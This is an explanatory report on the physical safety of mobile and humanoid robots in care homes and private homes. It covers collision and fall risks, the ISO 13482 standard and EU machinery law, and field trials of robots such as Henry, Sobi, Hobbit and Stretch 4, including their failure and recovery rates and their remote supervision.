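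Pressing the button also releases the robot and its wheels so that staff can move it by hand. This helps if Lio has trapped someone, but not if a resident is leaning on it. Lio resumes normal operation once someone releases the button, although it may be in a different place by then.

The published evidence on Lio's safety consists of a list of safety features and a delivery record. Lio may well be gentle on contact, but the clinic's data would have been more useful for judging safety if they had included how often the bumpers triggered and at what speed.

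### A robot that refills water bottles

Care-O-bot 4, a research robot from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, received new arms and sensors in the S³ project, which used refilling water bottles as a test task. *Refilling Water Bottles in Elderly Care Homes* (Odabasi, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a mobile robot would collect empty bottles from residents' rooms, take them to the kitchen and return the full ones to a table in each room.

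The individual components performed well, but isolated failures sometimes kept the robot from completing the whole job, as is typical of long tasks. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the robot completes only about 82 per cent of its attempts. Each failure can also leave the robot in an awkward position, for example with its arm stretched over a bedside table.

Care workers also filled in questionnaires about whether they would accept the robot. Neither the technical evaluation nor the questionnaires show how hard the arm would hit or pinch a resident. A contact test would have to include the glass bottle in the gripper, because a soft cover on the arm doesn't protect anyone from it. Testers could also have the robot drop a full bottle at the edge of a table, since that accident might be more likely than a collision with the arm.

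### Walking robots that can fall

Lio stays upright when its power fails, but a two-legged robot usually doesn't, because it has to keep adjusting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot can collapse onto whoever is beside it. Locking its joints doesn't reliably prevent this, because it may freeze in an unbalanced position. Prather and Keller report that humanoid robots are on average 163 cm tall and weigh 66 kg, and that nearly all have hard covers of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

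An average humanoid releases roughly 500 J when it falls, assuming its centre of mass is 0.8 m above the floor. A slow collision involves much less energy. Lio, for example, has less than 40 J of kinetic energy at top speed. Prather and Keller state that nobody knows which contact limits would suit humanoids, because ISO/TS 15066 deals with single robot arms.

They sketch one possible safeguard, as an illustration rather than a proposed rule. When a person comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, the robot puts both feet on the floor and stands almost still, positioned so that if it fell, it would fall away from the person. An average humanoid is 1.63 m tall, so in a care home it would have to stand still whenever someone came within that distance, which in most corridors means whenever anyone passes. If one resident were in front of it and another behind, it would have no safe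 direction to fall.

The report proposes tests in which engineers push a standing robot, make it walk over uneven ground, load it with weights and topple it to measure the force of the fall. At the time of the report, no published standard contained test methods for humanoids in particular. A five-year European research project had developed methods for measuring balance and other abilities, but none had become part of a standard. Work had started on an ISO safety standard for robots that balance actively, but it covers industrial robots.

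Engineers usually rate a safety system by its dangerous failures per hour, but a humanoid can fall without any part failing, because the floor is slippery or someone bumps into it. Prather and Keller argue that success rates for particular tasks and conditions describe the risk of falling better. A care home would want to know, for example, how often the robot falls when it is carrying a tray and a person with a walker brushes against it.

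Care homes can avoid most of this risk by choosing wheeled robots that stay upright when switched off. Care home floors already suit wheelchairs, so legs offer little advantage except on stairs, where a fall would be most dangerous.

### ISO 13482 and its revision

The first edition of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist people or transport them. Manufacturers have to assess the risks of each robot, including collisions, navigation errors, wrong autonomous decisions and people not noticing the robot. They can reduce a risk through safe design, protective measures or information for users. If Thomessen is right that residents with dementia cannot reliably learn rules about a machine, information for users does little to reduce the risk to them.

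The 2014 edition states that no complete, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. F&P Robotics claims that Lio complies with this edition, but compliance therefore cannot mean that Lio's impacts stay below an agreed limit for older people.

The standard also sets requirements for the reliability of safety functions such as stopping and speed control. For comparison, the most critical safety functions in industrial robots typically have to reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, 1,000 robots running ten hours a day would have about four such failures a year in total. This rate covers only failures of the safety system, so it excludes cases where a scanner works perfectly but its beam passes over a resident lying on the floor.

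ISO circulated a draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), for comment. The draft no longer covers robots that carry people, treats wearable robots in more detail, and adds clauses on cyber-security, data protection and robots that use lifts. It also has clauses on mental stress, instability after a collision and moving a robot in an emergency, all of which matter in a care home. An annex gives a method for evaluating braking distance, but only as an example.

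The 2014 edition suggested that later editions might include more complete figures for groups such as older people. Ten years later, the draft repeated a footnote from the first edition that manufacturers should consider whether data in two related standards are suitable for older people and children. One standard covers the speed at which people approach machines, and the other covers ergonomic design. Manufacturers therefore still have to judge for themselves whether those data suit care-home residents.

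ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as under approval in June 2026. The draft is due to replace the 2014 edition, so a manufacturer that advertises compliance should specify which edition it used.

### Limits for how people and robots affect each other

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revision in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so measuring the machine alone cannot show that it is safe. For example, a resident may step aside for a robot, which then plans a new route and startles her by turning the same way. She may fall even though neither has done anything unusual.

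Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but objects that it sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from how people and robots interact. He also argues that older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write it. "Whose gait sets the baseline?" he asks. The pain studies give his concern some support, since the people whose thresholds set the limits were younger and healthier than most care-home residents.

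His criticism needs some qualification, because the 2024 draft does include sections on verification and validation for both autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. The value of these checks depends on whether a manufacturer can fail them. A requirement to "consider" whether people notice the robot is much weaker than one under which nine out of ten older volunteers must notice it from 3 m away. Also, enforcing an ISO standard is the job of governments and courts, not the committee that writes it.

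Interactions are hard to test repeatably, because the same resident may react differently in the morning and the evening. But a committee could standardise some encounters, such as a robot meeting a person with a walker in a narrow corridor or approaching someone from behind. Testers could run these with older volunteers in safety harnesses and count how often the volunteers stepped back, stumbled or lost their grip on the walker. Such a test would come closer than a force instrument to the case that worries Thomessen, in which a resident falls from fright, though it would not cover every reaction.

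### What EU law adds

The European Union (EU) Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. ISO standards are voluntary, but if the EU adopts one as a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has annexes that relate its clauses to both the old directive and the new regulation.

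The regulation says that if a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, which closely resembles an operating boundary. A learned controller with a fixed safety filter fits this rule well. If the robot also learns how close each resident likes it to come, the manufacturer would have to fix the permitted range of distances in advance and test the robot at the closest distance in that range.

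These machines must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions. After a collision, these records could help investigators find out whether the robot failed to detect the resident or detected her and braked too late. But more detailed records may reveal more about her, so it would be better to store distances, speeds and commands than video from a bedroom.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and stop it. In a care home, this function could run on a tablet at the nurses' station. It doesn't replace the automatic protective stop, because a nurse may see a warning too late.

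Both editions of ISO 13482 exclude robots that are medical devices, which fall under separate rules. Under EU law, the main test is whether the manufacturer intends the product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. A robot that its manufacturer sells for monitoring a resident's heart condition probably has such a purpose, while an identical-looking robot sold for carrying trays does not.

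Lio came close to being a medical device during the COVID-19 pandemic, when F&P Robotics added a thermal camera to screen people for raised body temperature. If the robot detected a possible fever, staff checked the person's temperature with an approved medical thermometer. Such screening could make the robot a medical device, depending largely on the manufacturer's claims. But the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several uses if any of them falls within its scope, so a medical function would not necessarily exempt a delivery robot from its collision requirements.

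## Trials in care homes: how robots fail and recover

Trials in care homes can show how often a robot gets stuck on an ordinary day and who has to free it, which contact tests and certificates don't. The best-documented early ones took place at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit in Vienna in 2014 and 2015, where the robot Henry guided visitors, showed residents the menu and the news on its screen, and joined walking therapy. STRANDS, the European project that ran these trials, also ran a similar robot in an English office building, and some of the project's results combine the two sites.

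### Fixed limits, learned routes

Hawes and colleagues kept the same map throughout, although people moved the furniture, because Henry's laser could detect enough of the walls for the robot to work out its position. The approved connections and no-go zones also helped to keep Henry running by steering it away from places where it could get stuck and be unable to return to its charger, such as behind a table.

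Henry's software chose among the connections by searching its travel logs for repeating patterns, such as a corridor that fills up every day at noon. Suppose the direct route to the dining room takes 40 seconds and works 80 per cent of the time at noon, while a detour takes 70 seconds and works 99 per cent of the time. If each failure adds three minutes, the detour is better at noon, averaging 72 seconds against 76 for the direct route. By mid-afternoon, when the direct route works 98 per cent of the time, it averages only 44 seconds. Henry's planner balanced speed against reliability in a similar but more general way.

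A trip counted as a success if Henry got through. If a resident stepped back against the wall to let it pass, the log still showed a quick, successful trip, which made the planner more likely to choose that corridor again.

Henry may have tended to get stuck in the same places where people used its screen most, because screen use and getting stuck both depend on how many people are around. Its learned schedule for offering information could therefore send it into a crowded lounge that its learned routes would avoid.

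### Longer runs, fewer tasks

Hawes and colleagues measured reliability in two ways. Total system lifetime is how long the robot stays available. It resets to zero after a failure the robot can't recover from, or when an expert has to step in without the robot asking for help. Autonomy percentage is the share of the robot's permitted working time, usually office hours, that it spent on tasks. The researchers added this second measure because a robot that does nothing can easily have a long lifetime.

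| Vienna deployments | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 27.94 km | 23.41 km |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 865 |
| Separate runs | 18 | 5 |
| Longest run | 7 days 3 hours | 15 days 6 hours |
| Autonomy percentage | 38.80% | 53.51% |

The average run grew from about 28 hours to five and a half days. Most of the 2014 failures were software crashes and deadlocks. For 2015, the team tested the software more thoroughly and made it restart crashed programs automatically. These changes probably explain the longer runs better than anything Henry learned. Software or hardware faults ended six of the seven runs at the two sites in 2015, and the other ended when a decorator switched the robot off.

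Henry completed fewer than half as many tasks in 2015, even though its autonomy percentage rose. The mix of tasks may explain this, since offering information can take tens of minutes. But a robot can be busy for more of the day without helping people more, and Hawes and colleagues accept that neither measure covers the quality of the service.

### What Henry did when it got stuck

A monitoring program checked each movement between two points. When a movement failed, the program identified the type of failure and worked through a list of recovery behaviours. If the planner found no path, Henry did the following:

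1. It waited, then tried again. Clearing temporary obstacles from the costmap was sometimes enough, for example after a person had walked on.
2. It turned its head camera backwards and reversed along the path it had come by.
3. It asked for help on its screen and aloud, and kept asking.

If nothing on the list worked, the monitor reported the failure to the program that scheduled Henry's tasks, which could then try to send the robot somewhere else. Other failures had shorter lists, and after bumper contact Henry could only ask to be pushed.

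| Failure | Recovery behaviour | Successful attempts, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask for a push | 177 of 325 (54%) |
| No valid path | Wait and retry, reverse, ask for help | 707 of 1,700 (42%) |
| Stuck on carpet | Command higher speeds from the motors | 16 of 263 (6%) |

These figures combine the care home with the office, so they don't give a success rate for Vienna. They also count attempts, and one failure could lead to several attempts. A robot that reversed twice without success and then got a push would add two failed attempts and one successful one to the table. The 42 per cent is therefore not the chance that the robot eventually got free.

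A recovery attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre. By that definition, the two robots recovered 900 times over about 68 km, or once every 75 m. At least 177 separate incidents involved the bumper, nearly three per day of operation. This category does not distinguish touching a door frame from touching a resident's shin, although the difference matters a great deal for the resident's safety.

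Recovery behaviours can also be dangerous. A robot that drives its wheels faster to get off a carpet may lurch forward when they grip. This works 6 per cent of the time, so it hardly seems worth the risk near someone with a walker. Reversing is more useful, but in a walking group it would take the robot towards the residents behind it. Any speed limit or safety filter therefore has to apply to recovery behaviours as well as to normal driving.

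### Asking a resident for a push

A stuck robot can ask whoever is nearby for a push. This works well if that person is a nurse or a visitor. A resident with dementia may not understand the request, or she may understand it and let go of her walker to push a heavy machine.

Suppose the robot weighs 75 kg, like Lio, and needs a push of 4 per cent of its weight, about 29 N, to roll on carpet. The robot pushes back on her hands just as hard. In the earlier toppling example, a steady push of 25 N was enough to tip over an unsteady resident. She could brace herself by leaning forward, but might then fall when the robot rolls away.

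The person closest to the robot may be the one it has just hit. If its bumper is pressing against her leg, a voice that keeps asking her to push could frighten her and make her pull away awkwardly.

So the robot's spoken request is generally not safe for residents with dementia. The robot could instead announce that it has stopped and message staff. It could also limit spoken requests to people it can identify as staff, for instance by a badge. Both options need enough staff to respond, and the robot may block the corridor until someone comes.

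### A month with a walking group

Henry's work with physiotherapists gives a better idea of how such failures affect residents. *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) describes a 30-day trial in which the robot set the pace twice a week for indoor walking groups of residents with severe dementia. It played music as they walked and stopped to let the group catch up.

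The therapists liked much of this. Residents sang, clapped and whistled along. One restless woman oriented herself by the robot and stayed closer to the group, and the music helped a resident who had lost her speech take part more. But when the robot got stuck or had other trouble navigating, the therapists found it "more of a burden than a help".

Gerling and colleagues compared the reports from therapists and other staff with the system's logs and found different causes. Occasionally, the robot stopped and couldn't continue even after several minutes, for example because an extra computer had lost power. In other cases, it seemed stuck but moved on after a wait, sometimes a long one. The navigation software had not failed in these cases, but it treated people as stationary obstacles, and designers usually make robots stop and let people pass in uncertain situations. In a busy corridor,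 this can cause long waits and a stuttering motion. These waits would barely affect the robot's autonomy percentage, because a robot waiting in the middle of a walk is still on a task.

Staff also reported that the robot could seem threatening when it drove close to people or across their path. Gerling and colleagues point out that roboticists tend to call navigation safe if the robot doesn't drive into anyone. But people who use walkers can't easily step around a robot, and many older people become anxious near a moving machine because they are less sure of their footing. This supports Thomessen's concern that fright could cause falls, although the trial doesn't report any such falls.

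Residents also had trouble with the controls. Each therapist wore a card with a printed marker upside down, and turned it upright in front of the robot to stop it and open the full menu. Residents saw only one button, labelled "weiter" (German for "continue"), and often didn't understand it or forgot what it meant. People who struggle with one button are unlikely to do better with a spoken request to push the robot clear. The researchers had switched off the robot's speech for these walks and used jingles instead, because a robot that talks leads people to expect that it understands them, but many residents still tried to talk to it.

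### Sobi in a university corridor

A trial at Leibniz University Hannover shows how much the setting matters. *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a 150 kg information robot that patrolled one floor for 16 days, 12 of them working days. It covered 66.6 km, almost as far as the two STRANDS robots covered together in 2015.

Like Henry, Sobi waited and retried, then backed up, then asked for help. Waiting and retrying succeeded in 70.6 per cent of 194 attempts, and backing up in 48.8 per cent of 41. When Sobi lost its position, it first turned slowly on the spot, which worked in 84.2 per cent of 76 attempts. Unlike Henry, it sent its requests for help to a list of supervisors, who could steer it remotely or mark its position on the map. This worked all nine times they did it.

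Supervisors also had to step in four times without being asked. Twice, the software failed to send Sobi to its charger. Once, programs kept restarting one another until nothing worked. Once, the robot missed its dock and shut down, and somebody had to switch it on again by hand. It docked successfully on the other 27 attempts, but the one failure illustrates why Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend logging docking success in care homes.

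Sobi's longest lifetime was 90.6 hours and its autonomy percentage was 69%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Henry's, because Stuede and colleagues left out weekends and divided the time the robot spent moving by an eight-hour day, while Hawes and colleagues counted all time on tasks.

Sobi needed a person's help about once every 5 km, counting both kinds of intervention. That is impressive, but the corridor had no hoists, walkers or residents. Sobi sometimes asked for help because closed fire doors blocked its way. In many care homes, a fire alarm closes all such doors at once, so several robots could get stuck and ask for help while staff are evacuating residents.

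### Night patrols on a Spanish ward

The most informative recent trial took place on a hospital ward near Barcelona for older patients with bone and joint conditions. Gebellí and Ros (2025, *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*) designed a patrol robot with the nursing staff. It drove from room to room, day and night, and sent an alarm to the nurses' phones if it detected someone on the floor. For patients at high risk, it could also report an empty bed or a closed door.

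Over seven weeks of operation, the robot patrolled for 327.8 hours, covered 78.2 km and checked 7,656 rooms. It also needed a lot of help:

| What staff had to do | Number | On average |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an obstacle after a navigation alarm | 225 | Every 87 minutes of patrol |
| Press the emergency button | 45 | Every 7.3 hours |
| Restart the whole system | 36 | Every 9.1 hours |

These categories can overlap. When the robot still didn't work after a nurse cleared the way, she pressed the emergency button to release the motors and pushed it back to its dock. Presses to stop the robot in an actual emergency were extremely rare, so the 45 presses are not a count of near misses.

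The robot raised a navigation alarm about every 350 m, while Sobi needed human help only every 5 km. A ward full of trolleys is harder to navigate than an office corridor, and the robot also had to enter patients' rooms. The figures are more credible because Gebellí works for PAL Robotics, which makes the robot and had little to gain from publishing them.

None of the 225 alarms would have reset the robot's total system lifetime, as Hawes and colleagues define it, because the robot signalled for help and staff on site could give it. A robot can therefore have a lifetime of weeks even if it interrupts a nurse every hour and a half.

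The robot did even worse at its main job, detecting falls. All 14 of its fall alarms were false. Three patients fell, but the robot was idle or in other rooms. This is unsurprising, since it patrolled for an average of 6.7 hours a day and took about two and a half minutes per room, including the drive. Staff could tolerate one false fall alarm per 550 room checks, but the trial provides no detection rate for real falls. When a sceptical staff member lay down on the floor to test the robot, it didn't detect them.

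Some staff still found the robot reassuring. "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can," one of them said. Gebellí and Ros suspect a placebo effect on both staff and patients. They also found that by week ten, staff understood the robot less well than they thought, judging by their answers to factual questions. This is a safety problem if a nurse checks a room less often because she believes the robot is watching it.

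### Sharing a lift with residents

Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, tested a delivery robot in a three-storey building with 24 apartments at a German care facility. The robot had an arm to open doors and press lift buttons, and it completed 88.6 per cent of 79 tasks. A supervisor accompanied it throughout the trial to note unusual behaviour and recover it when necessary.

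The robot completed 41 of 44 lift rides. It let waiting people go first but asked to ride alone. Rides took just over two minutes on average and more than five at worst, which could be a long wait for a resident who needs the toilet.

The robot couldn't recover from some failures on its own. If it misjudged the position of a lift button, it could wrongly update its position on the map to a point inside a wall. Its software then registered a collision and stopped it from moving, although it needed to move to correct the mistake. In the lift, the robot had less than 4 cm of clearance behind it when it turned, and reflective walls interfered with its depth camera. One ride failed after the robot touched an obstacle it hadn't detected properly.

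The robot's arm stopped when the force at its hand exceeded a threshold. But the robot has to push doors to open them, and it couldn't easily tell a push from accidental contact. Schulze and colleagues ask whether the robot should be allowed to try again after a contact or should wait for a person. It should wait when residents are nearby, because if someone's hand is caught between the arm and the door, a second attempt would injure it again.

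They nevertheless conclude that the robot "cannot harm any people" and can run unattended. The trial doesn't support this. Even if nobody was hurt in any of the 79 tasks, the true injury rate could be as high as one in 26 tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. The supervisor may also have prevented some accidents. The claim depends on the robot's hardware, which needs the contact tests described earlier.

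### How long a robot waits for help

A blocked corridor is more dangerous the longer it stays blocked, but these trials provide little data on recovery times. Sobi's supervisors usually handled each request in less than a minute, not counting the time before they responded. Gebellí and Ros logged the time of each alarm and who dealt with it, but their summary gives only the number of alarms.

Planners therefore have to guess how often robots will fail and how long recovery will take. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots in a 200-bed hospital and assumes that 98 per cent of trips succeed and that recovery takes 12 minutes on average. It states that these assumptions don't come from robot data. It also tries success rates from 95 to 99.5 per cent, but the German delivery robot's 88.6 per cent and Lio's 85.5 per cent are both below that range.

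The simulation draws recovery times from an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. If the average is 12 minutes, one failure in 12 would take more than half an hour to fix. Real delays could be longer, as on the Spanish ward, where a hardware fault and a holiday together stopped the trial for three weeks. For an evacuation, the home needs to know how quickly staff can push the robot out of the way, which may take much less time than repairing it.

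### Pushing wheelchairs and supporting patients

Recovering from a failure can be harder when a person depends on the robot. In *HoLLiECares*, a project led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Schneider, Brünett and colleagues (2024) tested a two-armed robot in two German hospitals. One of its jobs was to push a wheelchair behind a patient practising walking, so that she could sit down at any time.

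This worked well in simulation. In the hospital, the researchers used a mannequin lighter than a patient, and the robot managed some bends. But its arms were stiff and didn't respond to the forces on them, so even slightly uneven floors jammed the mechanism. The planner kept steering despite the jams. The grippers broke, and the team ended the tests early to protect the arms.

The robot was also supposed to walk patients to examinations while they leaned on its forearm. The team tried parts of this by remote control, and patients were open to it, but the complete system never worked in the hospitals. The arm could support about 20 kg, far less than the weight of a patient who collapses onto it. The robot and a patient side by side were also too wide for the doors.

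Even a stronger robot would face problems that Schneider and colleagues leave unresolved. The robot can't catch a patient who faints, or talk through her worries as a nurse would if she changes her mind halfway and walks off. A delivery robot can reasonably wait, back up and call for help, but a patient leaning on a care robot may fall before anyone arrives.

### Counting injuries as well as hours

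Availability measures leave out most of what matters for such a patient. If Henry had startled a resident and she had fallen, the robot's lifetime would have continued and its task might have counted as complete. A cautious robot can score worse than a dangerous one, because it may complete fewer tasks if it makes long stops to let people pass. A manufacturer could raise its figures by making the robot stop less readily.

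A trial has to look for harm directly. *Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that did so with 72 patients at three hospitals in China. The patients had received radioactive iodine, so staff had reason to keep their distance. A robot took each patient's temperature and blood pressure and measured the radiation, and staff repeated the measurements with ordinary instruments. The researchers decided in advance which problems to record, including collisions, random movement, an overtight blood-pressure cuff and the robot leaving before it had finished.

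Twelve patients had 13 adverse events. None was serious, and the researchers attributed none to the robot. This is better evidence than a trial that doesn't mention injuries, but it is less reassuring than readers might expect from a randomised trial. Li and colleagues randomised only whether the robot or the staff took measurements first, so every patient met the robot and there was no group without it for comparing adverse events. With no robot-related events in 72 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 24.

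The patients were also between 20 and 60 years old. The trial excluded people with cognitive impairment, poor sight, hearing loss or heart disease, which would rule out most care-home residents.

In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, staff in three units, one of them for dementia care, rated collisions with a robot, falls or accidents it caused, and how unsafe they felt around it. The study reports no adverse events caused by the robot and no significant differences between two periods of use. But it classes some of the differences as large, which suggests there were too few staff to distinguish a real change from chance.

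Comparing two periods with a robot also can't show whether residents fall more often than they would without one. To find out, a home would have to count all falls in periods with and without the robot, including falls when nobody saw the robot nearby. In a home with ten falls a month, chance alone would typically change the count by about three from month to month. If the robot frightened residents into two extra falls a month, the increase could go unnoticed for a long time.

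## Trials in private homes: supervision from a distance

On the Spanish ward, nurses cleared obstacles from the patrol robot's path 225 times in seven weeks. In a private home, nobody may be available to do that. The resident may live alone or with a partner who is also frail, and the next visitor may not come until the next day. Space is also tighter. The Hobbit project, which put robots in older people's homes in three countries, found doors as narrow as 60 cm in Sweden. Its robot was 56 cm wide at the shoulder, so if it had stopped in one of those doorways, the resident could not have got past.

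The usual remedy is supervised autonomy, in which the robot acts by itself while a person watches, approves some actions, or takes over when needed. In a private home, that person is often somewhere else and sees only what the robot's cameras show.

### Who can stop the robot

Levels of supervision differ most in how quickly somebody can stop the robot. The times below are rough estimates that assume a working connection and an operator at her desk.

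| Degree | What the remote person does | Who can stop the robot | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | Follows the video and takes over if something looks wrong | The watcher | One to two seconds, if she is paying attention |
| Approval of chosen actions | Confirms certain actions, such as entering a bedroom or picking up a glass | The approver, by refusing | Before the action starts, but not reliably once it is under way |
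| Help on request | Nothing until the robot sends an alarm | The operator, once she has answered | Seconds to many minutes |
| Full teleoperation | Controls every movement | The operator, by releasing the controls | One to two seconds |

Conditions can change between a remote supervisor's approval and the robot's action. For example, if a daughter approves picking up a glass and the robot takes 40 seconds to reach the table, her father may have put his hand beside the glass by then. An approval should therefore expire after a few seconds, or the robot should ask again once it is in position.

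A robot can request help only if it detects that it is in trouble. If its wheel is pressing on a foot under a blanket and its sensors don't register the contact, it won't call anyone. Calling too often, on the other hand, may lead a household to stop using the robot. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten interviewees wanted a home robot to involve a caregiver in some cases of disorientation, but seven said that a caregiver's tolerance for a system strongly influences whether the household keeps using it.

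Somebody in the home can also press a stop button if they can reach it. Hobbit had a hardware on/off switch, but its developers concluded that it also needed a remote cancel button so that the user didn't have to walk up to a moving robot. A remote button would suit someone who has trouble standing, but a resident with dementia may not remember what it does.

### Hobbit: three weeks without a script

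Hobbit was a wheeled robot, 125 cm tall, with one arm. Its hardware cost about €16,000. It could pick things up from the floor, carry small objects, play music, lead exercises and call for help. It also patrolled the home for anyone who had fallen. Eighteen older people living alone in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had one at home for three weeks, for a total of 372 days. They could use any function whenever they liked, whereas earlier home trials had often followed a script. The statistical analysis covered 16 of them, aged 75 to 89, because data were missing for the other two.

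The robot drove autonomously, within limits. It kept its head pointed at the floor while it moved, partly to avoid hitting the user's feet. It had no rear-facing sensors, so it reversed only when leaving its charging station, where it had a clear space, and it announced this beforehand. A bumper around the base cut the drive on contact, but some kitchen shelves stuck out just above the bumper, where it couldn't detect them. Many homes also had thresholds up to 25 mm high, which the team covered with ramps.

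The project reports a "service rate" of over 98 per cent for navigation, which users found sufficient. If that means 98 of every 100 trips succeeded, a robot making 20 trips a day would fail about eight times in three weeks. An active 75-year-old who can push the robot aside may tolerate that, but someone who can't get out of her chair may not.

Picking up objects worked much less well, with no difficulties on only 18 per cent of the days, or about 67 of 372. Users still valued this function most, and with good reason, since a resident can trip over a dropped newspaper. But if the robot fails to pick something up, the resident might bend down beside it while its arm is still moving.

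Technical problems also weakened users' attachment to the robot over the three weeks. The developers later recommended a secure internet link to diagnose faults without travelling to the home. This suggests that the term "autonomous" fit the robot's driving better than its upkeep, which depended on the team.

Before the trials, the project's researchers asked older people what they wanted from such a robot. Of the 112 who answered the question, 86 per cent agreed that they would feel safe if it could call for help. After participants lived with the robot, the researchers found no significant change on the Falls Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire about how confident people are of doing everyday things without falling (p = 0.265). With only 16 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement. The scale also doesn't measure falls themselves, and a robot that raised confidence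 without preventing falls could do harm.

The trial can't establish a low injury rate either. Even if all 372 days had passed without an injury, the true rate could be as high as one every 124 days, by the rule of thumb used earlier. A later trial in the German city of Erfurt left robots in 20 single-person households for a week each, with no supervisor on site. This is a stricter test of the robots' independence, but it adds at most 140 days of observation.

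In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people with dementia used an autonomous social robot for cognitive stimulation therapy at home every day for a week. They resemble the residents Thomessen worries about more than Hobbit's users do, but 63 days of use in total are also too few to show how often rare injuries happen.

### Stretch 4 in New Hampshire

The Stretch 4 robot in Brian and Brenda Marquis's apartment rolls out several times a day to prompt Brian to eat, drink, exercise or take his medicine, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. It asks him to answer yes or no, then shows an exercise video on its screen. It doesn't lift him or hand him tablets, so most of its possible mistakes involve driving badly or giving the wrong prompt.

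Bad driving could still cause trouble. Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair, and the robot's charging station is between the kitchen and the bedroom. If the robot broke down in a narrow part of the apartment, she might not be able to get past it or drag it away. When she goes out, Brian is alone with it. She told the Associated Press that "Robbie's gonna take care of him", but the story doesn't mention anyone who can watch or stop the robot remotely.

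*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), the University of New Hampshire (UNH) laboratory's own account, describes pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. Sajay Arthanat, one of the project's leaders, calls the robots "fully autonomous", while Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, describes the system as "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". Both descriptions can be true, because a robot can choose its own actions and still need students to maintain it.

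UNH (2026) states that the system operates on its own and needs no daily maintenance. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026) studied two families who had the robot for at least three months. In contrast to UNH's account, Downs's poster on the work lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support as a limitation. None of these accounts gives the number of failures, the number of outside interventions or the time a family waited for help, which another household would need to know before leaving a person with dementia alone with the robot.

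In the system Downs describes, motion sensors detect when someone stands in front of the microwave for longer than a set time. The software treats this as a sign of confusion, and the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use the microwave. A fixed rule like this is easy to inspect, but it sends the robot up behind someone who may be confused and holding a hot bowl. The robot should therefore stop well short of the person and speak before it gets close.

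Her preliminary finding is that the robot eased the burden on caregivers, one of whom said the benefits outweighed the work she put in. This is encouraging, but the sample is only two families, and Arthanat supervised the thesis. Earlier interviews by Arthanat, Begum and colleagues (2020) had identified system failure and extra work for caregivers as obstacles to adoption, and having to free, restart and recharge a robot adds to that work.

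Changes to the robot's instructions are another form of outside help. *An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots* (Gu, Begum and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers commonly have to build every change to the care protocol into such robots by hand. Households often need these changes. One participant in the pilots asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes, then found it intrusive. Another household needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Caregivers should be able to switch off the shoe reminder themselves, but a change that sends the robot to a bedside in the dark needs a safety check first.

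The hardware has improved since Hobbit. Hello Robot's *Stretch Community News* (2026) describes a base that can move in any direction and sensors covering 360 degrees, which should make backing away safer. Autonomous docking is optional, and without it somebody has to put the robot on charge, which is a problem in a home where nobody can bend down.

Fetching is harder to do without a human operator. The typical Stretch 4 has a gripper that can hold out a bottle for someone to drink from. But an engineer was operating the robot that brought a colleague a drink at the university, according to the caption to an Associated Press photograph reproduced in Newswav's *Googly-eyed robot gives dementia-stricken husband his freedom back* (2026). The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the robot can do this safely by itself for Brian.

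Older studies of whether people accept such robots call for similar caution. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) cites a robot that helped people with dementia when they needed it. Both they and their caregivers accepted the robot, but a human teleoperator was making its decisions. They may have accepted it because of the operator's tact and timing, which an autonomous version would have to reproduce.

### Humanoids with remote operators

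Companies selling humanoids for the home rely much more heavily on teleoperation. California's 1X Technologies opened pre-orders for NEO, its $20,000 humanoid, in October 2025. According to DroneXL (2025), when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, every task required a remote operator who watched the home through the robot's cameras. The test is a year old and NEO may do more by itself now, but a buyer would need a newer independent test to confirm that.

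Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the owner schedules times for "Expert Mode" and lists the harder tasks, which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset carries out. 1X's chief executive says that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. That limit is useful in a care home or a frail person's kitchen if the robot enforces it, but if it is left to the operator, a busy or badly trained one may pick up a hot kettle anyway.

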